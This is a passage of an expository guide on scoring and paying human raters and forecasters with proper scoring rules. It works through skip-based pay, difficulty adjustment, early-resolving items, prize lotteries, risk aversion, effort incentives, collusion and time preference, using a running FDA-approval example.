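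Shah and Zhou prove that losing everything for one mistake follows from the mild requirement that workers get the minimum payment if every gold item they answer is wrong. Suppose a worker gets the first gold item wrong and skips the other two, so the payment is zero. If the worker is exactly 75% sure about the second item, they must be indifferent between skipping and answering it, so answering must also pay zero on average. Payments cannot be negative, so both a right and a wrong answer to the second item must pay zero. The same argument covers the third item.

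If the organiser drops that requirement, a more lenient scheme also works. It adds up payments of about 27 cents for each correct gold item, 20 cents for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. The threshold is still 75%, but someone who guesses at random on two-choice items can expect 40 cents, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying scheme.

Shah and Zhou tested their schemes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They ran nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech, with 35 workers on each version of each task. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the items they answered. On the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou also combined several workers' answers by majority vote, and the skipping scheme usually produced fewer errors than ordinary payment, often half as many or less, at a similar or lower cost. However, the workers on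 ordinary payment had no skip button, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the payment formula from that of the button.

The multiplying scheme is also sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect rater scored on three gold items loses the whole reward about 14% of the time. The adding scheme is therefore better for outcomes that the organiser has to look up later.

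### Comparing raters who judged different items

Raters seldom judge the same items, and some items are much easier than others. When raters can choose their items, an average Brier score rewards them for picking the easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) calculate in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should avoid every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly.

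One remedy is to score raters relative to the crowd. Metaculus uses a Peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Subtracting other people's scores doesn't change the incentive to report honestly, because a forecaster cannot change those scores by reporting a different probability.

Relative scores create other incentives. If the organiser averages them, raters have a reason to skip items on which the crowd is already nearly right. When the crowd says 5% and a rater knows the event won't happen, the rater can improve on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. If the organiser adds them up, raters gain by copying the crowd on every item. Suppose two raters give 40% and 80%, and a third copies their average of 60%. The copier's Brier score is 0.04 better than the other two raters' average score,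 whether or not the event happens. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions to discourage copying. Raters also have a reason to keep useful evidence to themselves, since helping others lowers their own relative score.

Another remedy is to adjust for difficulty. A rater who averages 0.20 on items where others average 0.25 has probably done better than one who averages 0.10 where others average 0.08. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes how ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI models and people, makes this adjustment. For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench uses the Brier score of the market's forecast as the measure of difficulty. For other questions, it uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for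 the question, and estimates all the numbers together.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjustment in simulations where the true ranking was known. Difficulty-adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.81 for Peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

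The adjustment isn't perfectly fair. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question was one unit worse, the average forecaster's was about two-thirds of a unit worse. Subtracting the market's full score therefore favors forecasters who happened to get hard questions. The effect can be small, as it was for ForecastBench's expert human forecasters, where correcting for their mix of questions changed a margin of 0.0173 over the market by 0.0006.

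The statistical model also requires overlap in the items that different raters score. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the human experts shared no questions, so their comparison depended entirely on a chain of other AI models. Someone organising raters can avoid much of this problem by assigning items at random and giving all raters some items in common.

### Items that can resolve early

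Raters may update a forecast several times before an item resolves, so the organiser has to decide how much each day's forecast counts. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, and several sites on the same software made the Brier score improper by averaging each forecaster's daily scores over the days until the question resolved. This gave the first days far more weight when the question resolved early.

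Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as No after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports r for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards expects

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

which is lowest when r is about 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. The drug item has the same weakness, because the FDA can approve the drug in March but the item can resolve as No only after the June deadline.

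The solution is to fix each day's weight before the item opens. If a year-long item resolves after two weeks, those two weeks count for only 2/52 of a full score, and the remaining days add nothing. The factor 2/52 applies to both outcomes, so 10% is again the best report. Metaculus uses this method, though it has to explain to users why a correct forecast earned so few points when the question resolved early.

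Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during the IARPA tournament, but the other participants voted against changing the score.

### Scoring only the dramatic outcomes

People tend to examine forecasts after something has gone wrong. An AI developer with limited time might likewise review its raters' work only when an answer has harmed a user. But if it scores only those cases, a rater's best strategy is to give every answer a 100% chance of causing harm.

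*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast, a large error given that the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over all cases, the good forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the good forecaster. This reversal occurs when outcomes are hard to predict and disappears when the available information is good enough.

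Giving dramatic outcomes extra weight is a milder version of the same mistake. If harmful cases count w times as much as harmless ones, a rater who believes the chance of harm is p gets the best expected Brier score by reporting

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If cases where the outcome occurs are weighted 10 times as heavily as the others, a rater who believes the probability is 5% gets the best expected score by reporting about 34%. This weighting distorts probabilities, but it is harmless for yes/no labels, where it only moves the threshold for saying yes.

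An organiser can still concentrate on high-stakes items by choosing or weighting them before anyone knows the outcomes. For instance, all answers about drug doses could count ten times as much as answers about film trivia, whether or not anyone came to harm. The organiser can also safely select cases by the rater's forecast, such as by checking every item that a rater gave more than a 90% chance of harm.

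For numerical forecasts, such as how many patients will suffer a side effect, Lerch and colleagues discuss proper scores that emphasise the extreme part of the range. With these scores, the good forecaster again ranks above the one who predicts extremes. But they may not be necessary. In one of the paper's simulations, the ordinary logarithmic score was often at least as good at telling a correct forecast from a flawed one, even when the flaw concerned extreme outcomes.

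## Turning scores into pay

Under a proper score, raters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe. Raters usually want money, so the pay scheme also has to make honest reporting their best choice. Paying everyone a fixed amount per Brier point does so for raters who care only about expected pay. Prizes for rank and bonuses for reaching a target do not, and even a fixed rate can fail when raters dislike risk.

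### Prizes for the best rater

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that a contest with one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. An organiser can run a contest without meaning to, for example by renewing the contracts of only the top tenth of its raters.

Suppose Dana and Eli both forecast the FDA's decision on the drug, and the one with the better Brier score wins $100. Dana thinks approval is 80% likely and expects Eli to report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the FDA does not approve the drug, whereas if she reports 95%, she wins if it does. By her own estimate, exaggerating raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%, even though it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18.

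The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

Longer contests leave less room for luck, but ten questions are not enough. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with ten yes/no questions and 35 forecasters of different types. The skilled forecasters who randomly moved their answer to 0% or 100% on the question they were least sure about reached the top five most often. The skilled forecasters who reported honestly got there least often, behind even the unskilled ones, whose larger errors were sometimes lucky.

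Real contestants do this too. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, held on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. A rater can report infinitely many probabilities, but there are only as many possible winners as there are raters, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones. They instead use accuracy to set each rater's chance of winning, then draw the winner at random.

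For a single item, the organiser first turns each Brier score into a score s = 1 − Brier, so that higher is better. With n raters, rater i then wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (sᵢ − average s of the other raters)

Each rater starts with an equal chance of winning the prize, which goes up or down depending on how well they scored compared with the others. The chances always add up to 1. Dividing each score by the total score would also give chances that add up to 1, but raters would then have a reason to shift their forecasts towards the less likely outcome, because the total depends on the outcome.

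In the contest with Eli, an honest Dana now has a 48.5% chance of winning if the FDA approves the drug and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't. By her own estimate, her overall chance is 50.5%, and reporting 95% would reduce it to 49.4%. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because she either wins the prize or does not.

However, the lottery often picks someone other than the best rater. With one item and n raters, even a perfect rater's chance of winning is at most 2/n, or 2% with 100 raters. For contests with many items, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each item and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of items grows, the best rater's chance of winning approaches 100%. Raters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as information about one item doesn't help them predict the others. That condition could fail for a batch of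 drug approvals, since a change in FDA policy might affect all of them.

The number of items needed can be very large. Suppose ten raters judge the same items, and the best has an average Brier score of 0.15 while the others all have 0.20. The best rater wins about 10.5% of the lotteries and each of the others about 9.9%. Over 100 items, the best rater can expect about half a win more than each of the others, while luck typically moves each rater's total by about three wins. The best rater becomes a strong favourite to win the most lotteries only after tens of thousands of items.

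Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of items this method needs grows roughly in proportion to n log n. They offer an alternative that is only approximately truthful, but whose required number of items grows only with log n. A rater whose scores add up to T wins with probability proportional to e^(ηT), where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. No rater can gain by reporting a probability more than 4η from their belief, so with η = 0.0025 reports should be honest to within one percentage point.

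Their guarantees require too many items to be practical. Suppose an organiser wants to be 95% sure of choosing, from 100 raters, one whose mean squared error against the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best. The proofs guarantee this with about 166,000 items under the alternative and 444,000 under the lottery. These are worst-case figures, and real contests may need far fewer. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) adapts the lottery for organisers who choose a forecaster in every round. For most rating projects, paying all raters according to their own scores is simpler than choosing a winner.

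### Raters who dislike risk

Suppose an organiser pays $10 × (1 − Brier score) for each item. A rater who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% gets $9.60 if it happens and $3.60 if it doesn't, or $8.40 on average. Reporting 50% pays $7.50 either way. A cautious rater may give up some expected pay to narrow the gap between the two payments by moving the report towards 50%. If the rater's utility is the square root of the payment, the best report is about 74%.

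Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that every proper score has this effect on risk-averse raters, provided that a report of 50% pays the same whatever happens. The effect is stronger for raters who dislike risk more. Raising pay doesn't reliably fix the problem, because in theory it can make the distortion larger or smaller, and for the square-root rater it changes nothing. When people predicted dice rolls in their experiment, higher pay increased the distortion. Removing pay reduced the distortion but made the answers noisier.

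*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposes a neater solution, which is to pay raters in lottery tickets. After the item resolves, the organiser computes the Brier score and draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The rater wins a fixed prize if the Brier score is below that number, so the chance of winning is 1 − Brier score. Because only two payments are possible, anyone who prefers the larger one should want the best chance of getting it. A rater who believes an outcome is 80% likely therefore does best by reporting 80%, however much they dislike risk.

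In the first test of the method, 153 students in Japan predicted the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Hossain and Okui describe the experiment in an earlier version of the paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010). The students knew how many balls of each colour the urn contained, so the researchers knew the right answer. The students' reports were closer to the right answer when they played for a fixed prize than when their pay depended directly on the squared error.

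### When explaining the incentive backfires

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the lottery method works because people understand its incentives. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. Students only had to repeat the number to have the best chance of winning the $8 prize. Each session had ten rounds, and each version of the experiment had about 60 students.

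In the main version, students could see how each possible report would affect their chance of winning. The table shows some of these chances for a student who knows that red has an 80% chance.

| Report for red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

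Changing an answer from 80% to 70% lowers the overall chance of a prize by only one percentage point, but raises it by 15 points if the urn is blue. Many students evidently found this tempting. One explained afterwards that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

A second version added a calculator that worked out the overall chance. A third removed all the figures and told students only that they could win $8 and that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning it.

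| What students had | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Figures and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The figures also made errors towards 50% more common. When the true chance was not 50%, such errors made up 28.3% of reports in the main version, compared with 5.8% in the version without figures. In another version, students started without figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

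The distortion also affected beliefs that people had to form for themselves. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of why men enter competitions more often than women. They confirmed its finding that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain the difference, but the confidence gap disappeared when participants were shown the figures. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest reports.

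An organiser should therefore tell raters, truthfully, that honest probabilities give them the best expected reward, and offer the formula to anyone who wants it. Only one of the 60 students in the version without figures asked for the details. It is a bad idea to show a payoff table next to the answer box or to tell raters after each item how much it earned. The organiser can still tell them what happened and how well calibrated they were.

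It is less clear how long this would work with professional raters, who have months to work out the formula and compare notes. But if their pay adds up small amounts from hundreds of unrelated items, a bad result on one hardly matters, so they have less reason to play safe than students in a laboratory do.

### Paying for careful work

Paying raters by a proper score can also reward effort very little. In the earlier example, reading the trial data would move a rater's forecast from 70% to either 90% or 50%, which improves the expected Brier score by only 0.04. If the pay is $7 × (1 − Brier score), the rater can expect $5.53 without reading the data and $5.81 after reading it, and few people would do that work for an extra 28 cents.

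*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) looks for the score that gives the strongest incentive when a rater either makes an effort or doesn't, and payments have to stay within fixed limits. The best one is V-shaped, which means that the honest rater's expected pay is lowest at the starting belief and rises in a straight line on either side. For the drug, such a schedule could look like this:

| Rater's report | FDA approves | FDA does not approve |
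|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | $3 | $0 |
| Below 70% | $0 | $7 |

A rater who has read nothing and still puts the probability at 70% can expect $2.10 from either row. If the trial data raise that estimate to 90%, the first row is worth $2.70. If they lower it to 50%, the second row is worth $3.50. The average is $3.10, so reading the data now earns an extra dollar on average. The largest possible payment is still $7, but the reward for effort is more than three times as large and the organiser spends about half as much.

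The schedule is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same for a report of 71% as for one of 99%. Adding a small payment based on the Brier score makes it strictly proper. The organiser also needs a good idea of what raters believe before they do any work. If a rater starts at 90% and research would only move the forecast to 85% or 95%, the schedule pays nothing extra for doing the research.

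Raters usually divide their effort among many items. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) shows that one of two simple designs always comes within a constant factor of the best possible design. The organiser either adds up separate scores and cuts off the total at the limits of the budget, or pays the maximum when the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise.

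Like a contest, a bonus for reaching a target average Brier score can give raters a reason to misreport their beliefs. If a rater needs a Brier score of 0.04 or lower on the last item to earn the bonus, they have to report at least 80% or at most 20% to have a chance at it, even if they believe the probability is 70%.

### Raters with a stake in the outcome

A rater who owns shares in a drug company already gains if the FDA approves its drug. Armantier and Treich show that a risk-averse person in this position reports too low a probability, because a low forecast pays more if the drug is rejected and so insures against that outcome. If raters can also bet on the event, their reports may not depend on their beliefs at all over some range. Paying in lottery tickets does not help. Hossain and Okui cite a proof that no scoring rule can recover the beliefs of someone with a stake unless the organiser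 knows exactly how that person values money. The practical solution is to ask raters about their interests and give them items in which they have no stake.

Some raters can change the outcomes they predict. A person rating AI answers is unlikely to sway the FDA, but a rater who predicts a slow judge's verdict might well influence the judge, for example through notes that the judge reads. A rater who predicts whether a user will follow some advice could contact the user. A proper score then rewards the rater for making the forecast come true, so the organiser should keep raters away from the people whose decisions determine the outcomes.

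### Raters who work against each other, or together

When pay depends on beating other people, raters have a reason to keep their evidence secret. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on at most 16% of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said they had cut back on comments, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that sharing was against their interests. The organisers of one tournament with a $50,000 prize fund began requiring at least three comments from each participant.

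Raters could also mislead each other. In 2017 a little-known group, Delphi Analytica, published a suspicious poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents. Anyone who knew the poll was false could have profited. In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen did not consider this an urgent problem for forecasting platforms, but they expected it to grow with the size of the prizes.

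A rater can also improve a relative score by creating fake accounts. Suppose a rater and four others all have a Brier score of 0.20. If the rater adds five fake accounts that each score 0.81, the average of everyone else rises to 0.54, and the rater looks far better than average. Checking identities helps, and so does comparing raters with a forecast the organiser recorded in advance, because fake accounts can't change it.

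Raters can profit from collusion even when nobody's score depends on anyone else's. Suppose two raters believe 60% and 80%, and agree to split their earnings. If both report 70%, their combined Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.18 if the event happens, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it doesn't, so they gain either way. Because their reports are identical, the organiser can no longer tell which rater is the better forecaster. Assigning items at random from a large pool makes such deals harder, because the partners will seldom judge the same item.

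Sempere and Lawsen's main remedy for secrecy is to reward a group for the accuracy of its joint forecast, so that members gain by sharing what they know. But members of a large group are tempted to leave the work to others. A compromise is to pay each rater partly for their own Brier score and partly for the crowd's. Suppose each rater earns $10 for every point by which the crowd's Brier score improves. If one rater's evidence moves the crowd's forecast that the FDA will approve a drug from 60% to 80%, and the FDA approves it, that rater earns an extra $1.20 for sharing the evidence. The organiser has to pay these amounts directly, without knowing the total cost in advance, because using them to divide a fixed prize would make the raters compete with each other again.

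This scheme needs one more safeguard, because raters can gain by misreporting what they believe. Suppose the crowd's forecast is the average of ten raters' forecasts, nine of which are 50%, and the two parts of the pay count equally. A tenth rater who believes 80% does best by reporting about 83%, because this moves the average closer to 80%. The organiser can prevent this by hiding each rater's forecast from the others and leaving it out of the crowd forecast used to pay that rater.

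Sharing also makes it harder to tell who is skilled, since raters who have read each other's notes tend to give similar answers. An organiser who needs individual track records can collect a private forecast from each rater before they share evidence, and use it to score that rater. The organiser can then let the raters share evidence and pay them as a group for a second forecast.

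## Handling the wait between judgement and outcome

Raters who predict in late January what the FDA will decide may have to wait until July for their scores. Most people would rather be paid now than in five months, and that preference can distort their forecasts if the payment date depends on the outcome.

### Fixed-date and time-varying events

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of event. A fixed-date event, such as Republicans controlling the US Senate after the 2022 election, resolves on a scheduled day whichever way it turns out. A time-varying event, such as Emmanuel Macron dissolving the French National Assembly before the end of his term, can happen on any day before a deadline.

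The drug approval is a time-varying event because it can resolve Yes months before it can resolve No. If the organiser pays as soon as the item resolves, a rater who gave approval a high probability might collect a large payment in March, while one who gave it a low probability has to wait until the summer for theirs.

Fixing each day's weight in advance keeps an average of daily scores proper when items resolve early, but it does not solve this problem because it does not change when raters are paid.

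### How impatience raises a forecast

Suppose the FDA can approve the drug either in March or at the end of June. A rater believes that it will do so by the deadline with probability p, which includes a probability q of approval in March. The rater values a payment in March 1 + r times as much as the same payment in June. If the rater reports G, the expected Brier score, weighted by how much the rater cares about each payment, is

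q(1 + r)(1 − G)² + (p − q)(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G²

The three terms cover approval in March, approval in June and no approval. The first two add up to (p + qr)(1 − G)², and the whole expression is lowest when

G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

With p = 0.4, q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the rater's best report is 0.5/1.1, or about 45%, although the rater believes 40%. Another strictly proper score does not help, because the extra weight on early approval distorts all of them.

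Ordinary interest rates would hardly change the best report, which is 40.2% if r is 0.02. But if raters lose unpaid money when they leave the project, and this rater sees a one in three chance of leaving between March and June, a payment in March is worth 1.5 times as much as one in June. That makes r 0.5 even if the rater is perfectly patient.

The direction of the distortion depends on which answer can come early. If the organiser asks whether the FDA will miss the date, the same rater reports 55% instead of 60%. Some items, such as whether a particular person will succeed a company's chief executive, can resolve early either way, so the distortion could go in either direction.

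Asking raters when something will happen does not avoid the problem. Suppose an event is certain to happen within a year and is equally likely on every day. A rater who values a payment at the end of the year 39% less than one today does best to report a 56% chance that the event will happen in the first six months, even though the true chance is 50%.

### The test on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this distortion on Metaculus, where forecasters earn reputation points soon after a question resolves. They sorted the platform's yes/no questions by hand and compared 775 about fixed-date events with 798 about events that could happen early but could not be ruled out early.

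Different people might choose different kinds of question, so the researchers compared each person's forecasts on fixed-date events with the same person's forecasts on time-varying events. They selected 202 people who had each forecast at least 40 events of each kind. For each person, they fitted a separate line relating forecasts to observed frequencies for each kind, then averaged the differences. They also reweighted the data to balance the topics, because elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date events but only 3% of those on time-varying events.

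| How often the events happened | Typical forecast, fixed-date | Typical forecast, time-varying |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

The gap remained when the researchers kept only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last. Miscalibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score for time-varying events and 0.002 for fixed-date events. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that removing the difference would improve accuracy on time-varying events by at least 3.5%.

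### Impatience or a bias in judgement

Forecasters may simply expect things to happen sooner than they do. Hoga and Lehmann accept that their main comparison cannot rule this out, but they point to 197 questions that could be settled early only with a No, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Impatience should make forecasts too low on these questions, and on average they were. The researchers think it implausible that a bias in judgement would change direction in this way.

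This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pattern was less clear than in the main comparison and most of these questions were about sports competitions. The results do rule out a general habit of saying Yes. But someone who overestimates the chance of sudden events might also overestimate the chance that a team will be eliminated early, which would lower their forecast of its chance of winning.

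The size of the gap is also hard to explain by impatience alone. For impatience to turn a belief of 70% into a report of 79%, a forecaster would have to value points from an early resolution at least 1.6 times as much as points from a late one. That is a steep discount, given that half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead. The gap is even harder to explain at the top of the range, where time-varying events happened no more than 90% of the time even when forecasters were almost certain of them. For impatience to turn a belief of 90% into a report of 99%, a forecaster would have to value early points about 11 times as much as late ones.

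Some forecasters do respond to the wait. Sempere and Lawsen quote a comment from one of the top 1% of forecasters on CSET-Foretell about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would earn a lot of points, but a No would probably take five years to resolve, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

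Impatience and a bias in judgement probably both contribute to the error. Hoga and Lehmann call for a controlled experiment, which could pay half the forecasters when a question resolves and the other half on a fixed date. Until someone runs one, an organiser should check raters' calibration on time-varying items separately, because changing the payment date would remove only the error that comes from impatience.

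### Four remedies

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies, all of which have drawbacks.

The organiser can increase later payments to make up for the wait. If r is 0.5, a payment in June should be 1.5 times as large as one in March. But the organiser would need to know how impatient each rater is. If the rater who believes 40% has an r of only 0.1, the larger June payment overcorrects, and the rater's best report falls to about 37%.

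Another option is to stop paying raters for accuracy. They then have no financial reason to exaggerate, but also none to research carefully. They may still care about their reputation, which was the main reward on Metaculus.

The organiser can also try to correct the forecasts afterwards. In the example, this would mean turning 45% back into 40%. But the correction depends on r and q, and q is a belief that the rater hasn't reported.

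Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy for most purposes is to turn the time-varying event into a fixed-date one. The organiser asks whether the FDA will have approved the drug by 30 June and pays everyone on 15 July, even if the approval came in March. Impatience then reduces the value of every possible payment by the same proportion, so 40% is again the best report.

This approach loses some information about timing. The organiser can recover part of it by asking about several dates, such as the end of each month, and paying for each one separately. The deadline also can't be so distant that raters stop caring about the payment. A rater whose forecast comes true before the payment date will still get some credit from colleagues straight away. The organiser can avoid adding to that credit by updating any leaderboard only on payment days.

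### Scoring only what has resolved so far

An organiser can get an early estimate of raters' skill by scoring only the judgements whose outcomes are already known, but this estimate is biased even if every rater is honest and patient.

Suppose 100 drugs each have a 40% chance of approval by 30 June. The FDA approves 20 by the end of March and another 20 by the deadline. One rater correctly gives every drug a 40% chance, while another gives every drug 90%.

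| Items scored | Share approved | Brier score of the 40% rater | Brier score of the 90% rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the end of March (20) | 100% | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| All items, after the deadline (100) | 40% | 0.24 | 0.49 |

In March, the organiser would rank the wrong rater first. The bias is smaller in a project that has been running for a while, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose the organiser adds these 20 approvals to an earlier batch of 100 drugs, of which the FDA approved 40. Half of the 120 resolved items are now approvals, so a rater who correctly says 40% every time looks too pessimistic.

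The organiser can avoid this by leaving an item out until its deadline has passed, even if the answer is already known. Hoga and Lehmann likewise excluded 35 events that might still have been open when they collected their data.

Sorting items by how long they took to resolve causes the same problem. In the example, every item that resolved within two months was an approval. To compare a rater's accuracy on short and long horizons, the organiser should sort items by their deadlines, which are known in advance.

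Writing the items can introduce a similar bias. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) criticises datasets of questions that language models generated from news articles, because news articles mostly report things that happened. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened, so a rater can guess the answer from the wording. Adding slightly altered questions with the opposite answer only partly solves the problem. Writing items before the events is safer.

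### Scoring raters who revise

Raters learn more about the drug as the months pass, and the organiser wants them to update their forecasts. One way to encourage this is to score the forecast that stands on each day and average the results. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) explains that this kind of averaging rewards people for being right early and for as long as possible. The disadvantage is that a last-minute forecast has very little effect on the average.

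Suppose bad news lowers a rater's belief in approval from 70% to 40%. Each day the rater leaves the old forecast in place adds 0.09 (0.3²) to that day's expected Brier score. Over one month of a five-month item, this adds 0.018 to the average. If the organiser pays $10 × (1 − Brier score), waiting a month to update costs the rater 18 cents. Updating promptly is the best policy, but the reward is too small to make anyone check the news daily.

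Raters may also start late. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of treating the days before a rater's first forecast. Suppose the FDA approves the drug on 30 June. Fay gives approval a 60% chance from the start of February and 90% from the start of April. Gus makes no forecast until April, then also gives 90%.

| Scoring method | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|
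| Average only the days with a forecast | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| Give missing days the group's average score, here 0.12 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| Score missing days as a 50% forecast | 0.070 | 0.106 |
| Score missing days as 50% and weight the five months 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.040 | 0.058 |

Gus gave the organiser less information than Fay, but the first two methods give him the better score. Using the group's average still rewards delay because Gus benefits from other people's work while he waits. Treating missing days as 50% puts Fay ahead.

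The last row is a monthly version of the time-weighted Brier score that Schuler and colleagues propose. If w is the weight of a day, the score is

sum of (w × that day's Brier score) / sum of w

The weights rise over time because forecasting usually gets easier as an event approaches, so a late mistake is stronger evidence of poor skill than an early one. Schuler and colleagues recommend increasing them linearly.

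This score was tested on simulated tournaments and on IARPA tournament data covering 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. In the simulations, it measured skill more reliably than averaging only the days with a forecast, but this advantage disappeared when skilled forecasters were no more likely than others to start early. In the real data, "superforecasters", the top 2% in earlier rounds, scored highest. However, the results were almost identical to those from using equal weights and scoring missing days as 50% forecasts, so most of the benefit seems to come from penalising missing days.

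Dividing by the total weight of all days up to the deadline, not just those before the item resolved, matters even more with rising weights. In the earlier example of a year-long item with a 10% chance of an early Yes, dividing by only the weight of the days before resolution would make the best report for the first two weeks about 99%, compared with 74% under equal weights.

A developer who trains a reward model in February has to use the rater's February forecast, so later revisions come too late to help. Metaculus also uses a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast that stands at a specified time. An organiser could pay raters by their spot score on the day the labels enter training, and pay less for later revisions. Raters would then have a reason to do most of their research at the beginning.

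### Raters who can see each other's forecasts

Revisions create another problem when forecasts are public. Many prediction markets in effect pay each person for how much they improve on the previous public forecast, which can make it profitable to hide information and reveal it later. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert and the public try to predict a number.

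Each clue about the number is either too high or too low by the same unknown amount, with equal chances. Anyone who has seen one clue of each kind can average them to find the exact number. The expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert is honest on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of working out the number on Monday, which leaves the expert nothing to add. If the expert stays silent on Sunday, the expert has a 75% chance of being able to announce the number on Tuesday and take the full reward.

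Ban compares three ways to prevent this. Paying everyone the score of the final public forecast removes the reason to hide information, as other group rewards do, but gives nobody a reason to hurry. If each person is paid only the lowest of their scores, they do best to forecast once, so the organiser loses their later updates.

The method that Ban prefers gives later forecasts less weight. Let S be the Brier score with its sign reversed. Someone who replaces an old public forecast with a new one receives

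k(new) × S(new) − k(old) × S(old)

where k is a weight that depends on when each forecast was made and falls over time. Suppose misleading the public worsens an expert's first score by 0.05 on average, but lets the expert gain 0.08 later by correcting the resulting error. With equal weights, lying pays. If later forecasts count half as much, the later gain shrinks to 0.04 and honesty is better.

Ban proves that, under fairly mild conditions, forecasters do best by reporting honestly and promptly if the weights fall steeply enough. The method fails when people's clues fit together perfectly, as in the example with the expert. Ban suggests reducing the weight with each new forecast rather than each day, so that it falls fastest when news breaks and everyone is updating, but says this advice is partly speculative.

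Most organisers of rating projects can keep forecasts private until the item resolves. Raters then can't mislead each other or profit from each other's mistakes, and daily scores with fixed weights are enough to reward prompt updates.

### Planning the payments

Raters need some income while they wait. An organiser could pay $3 for each drug forecast when the rater submits it, then $4 × (1 − Brier score) on 15 July. The first payment doesn't depend on the probability the rater gives, so it creates no reason to misreport. It also doesn't reward accuracy, so the organiser needs another way to check that raters are doing the work.

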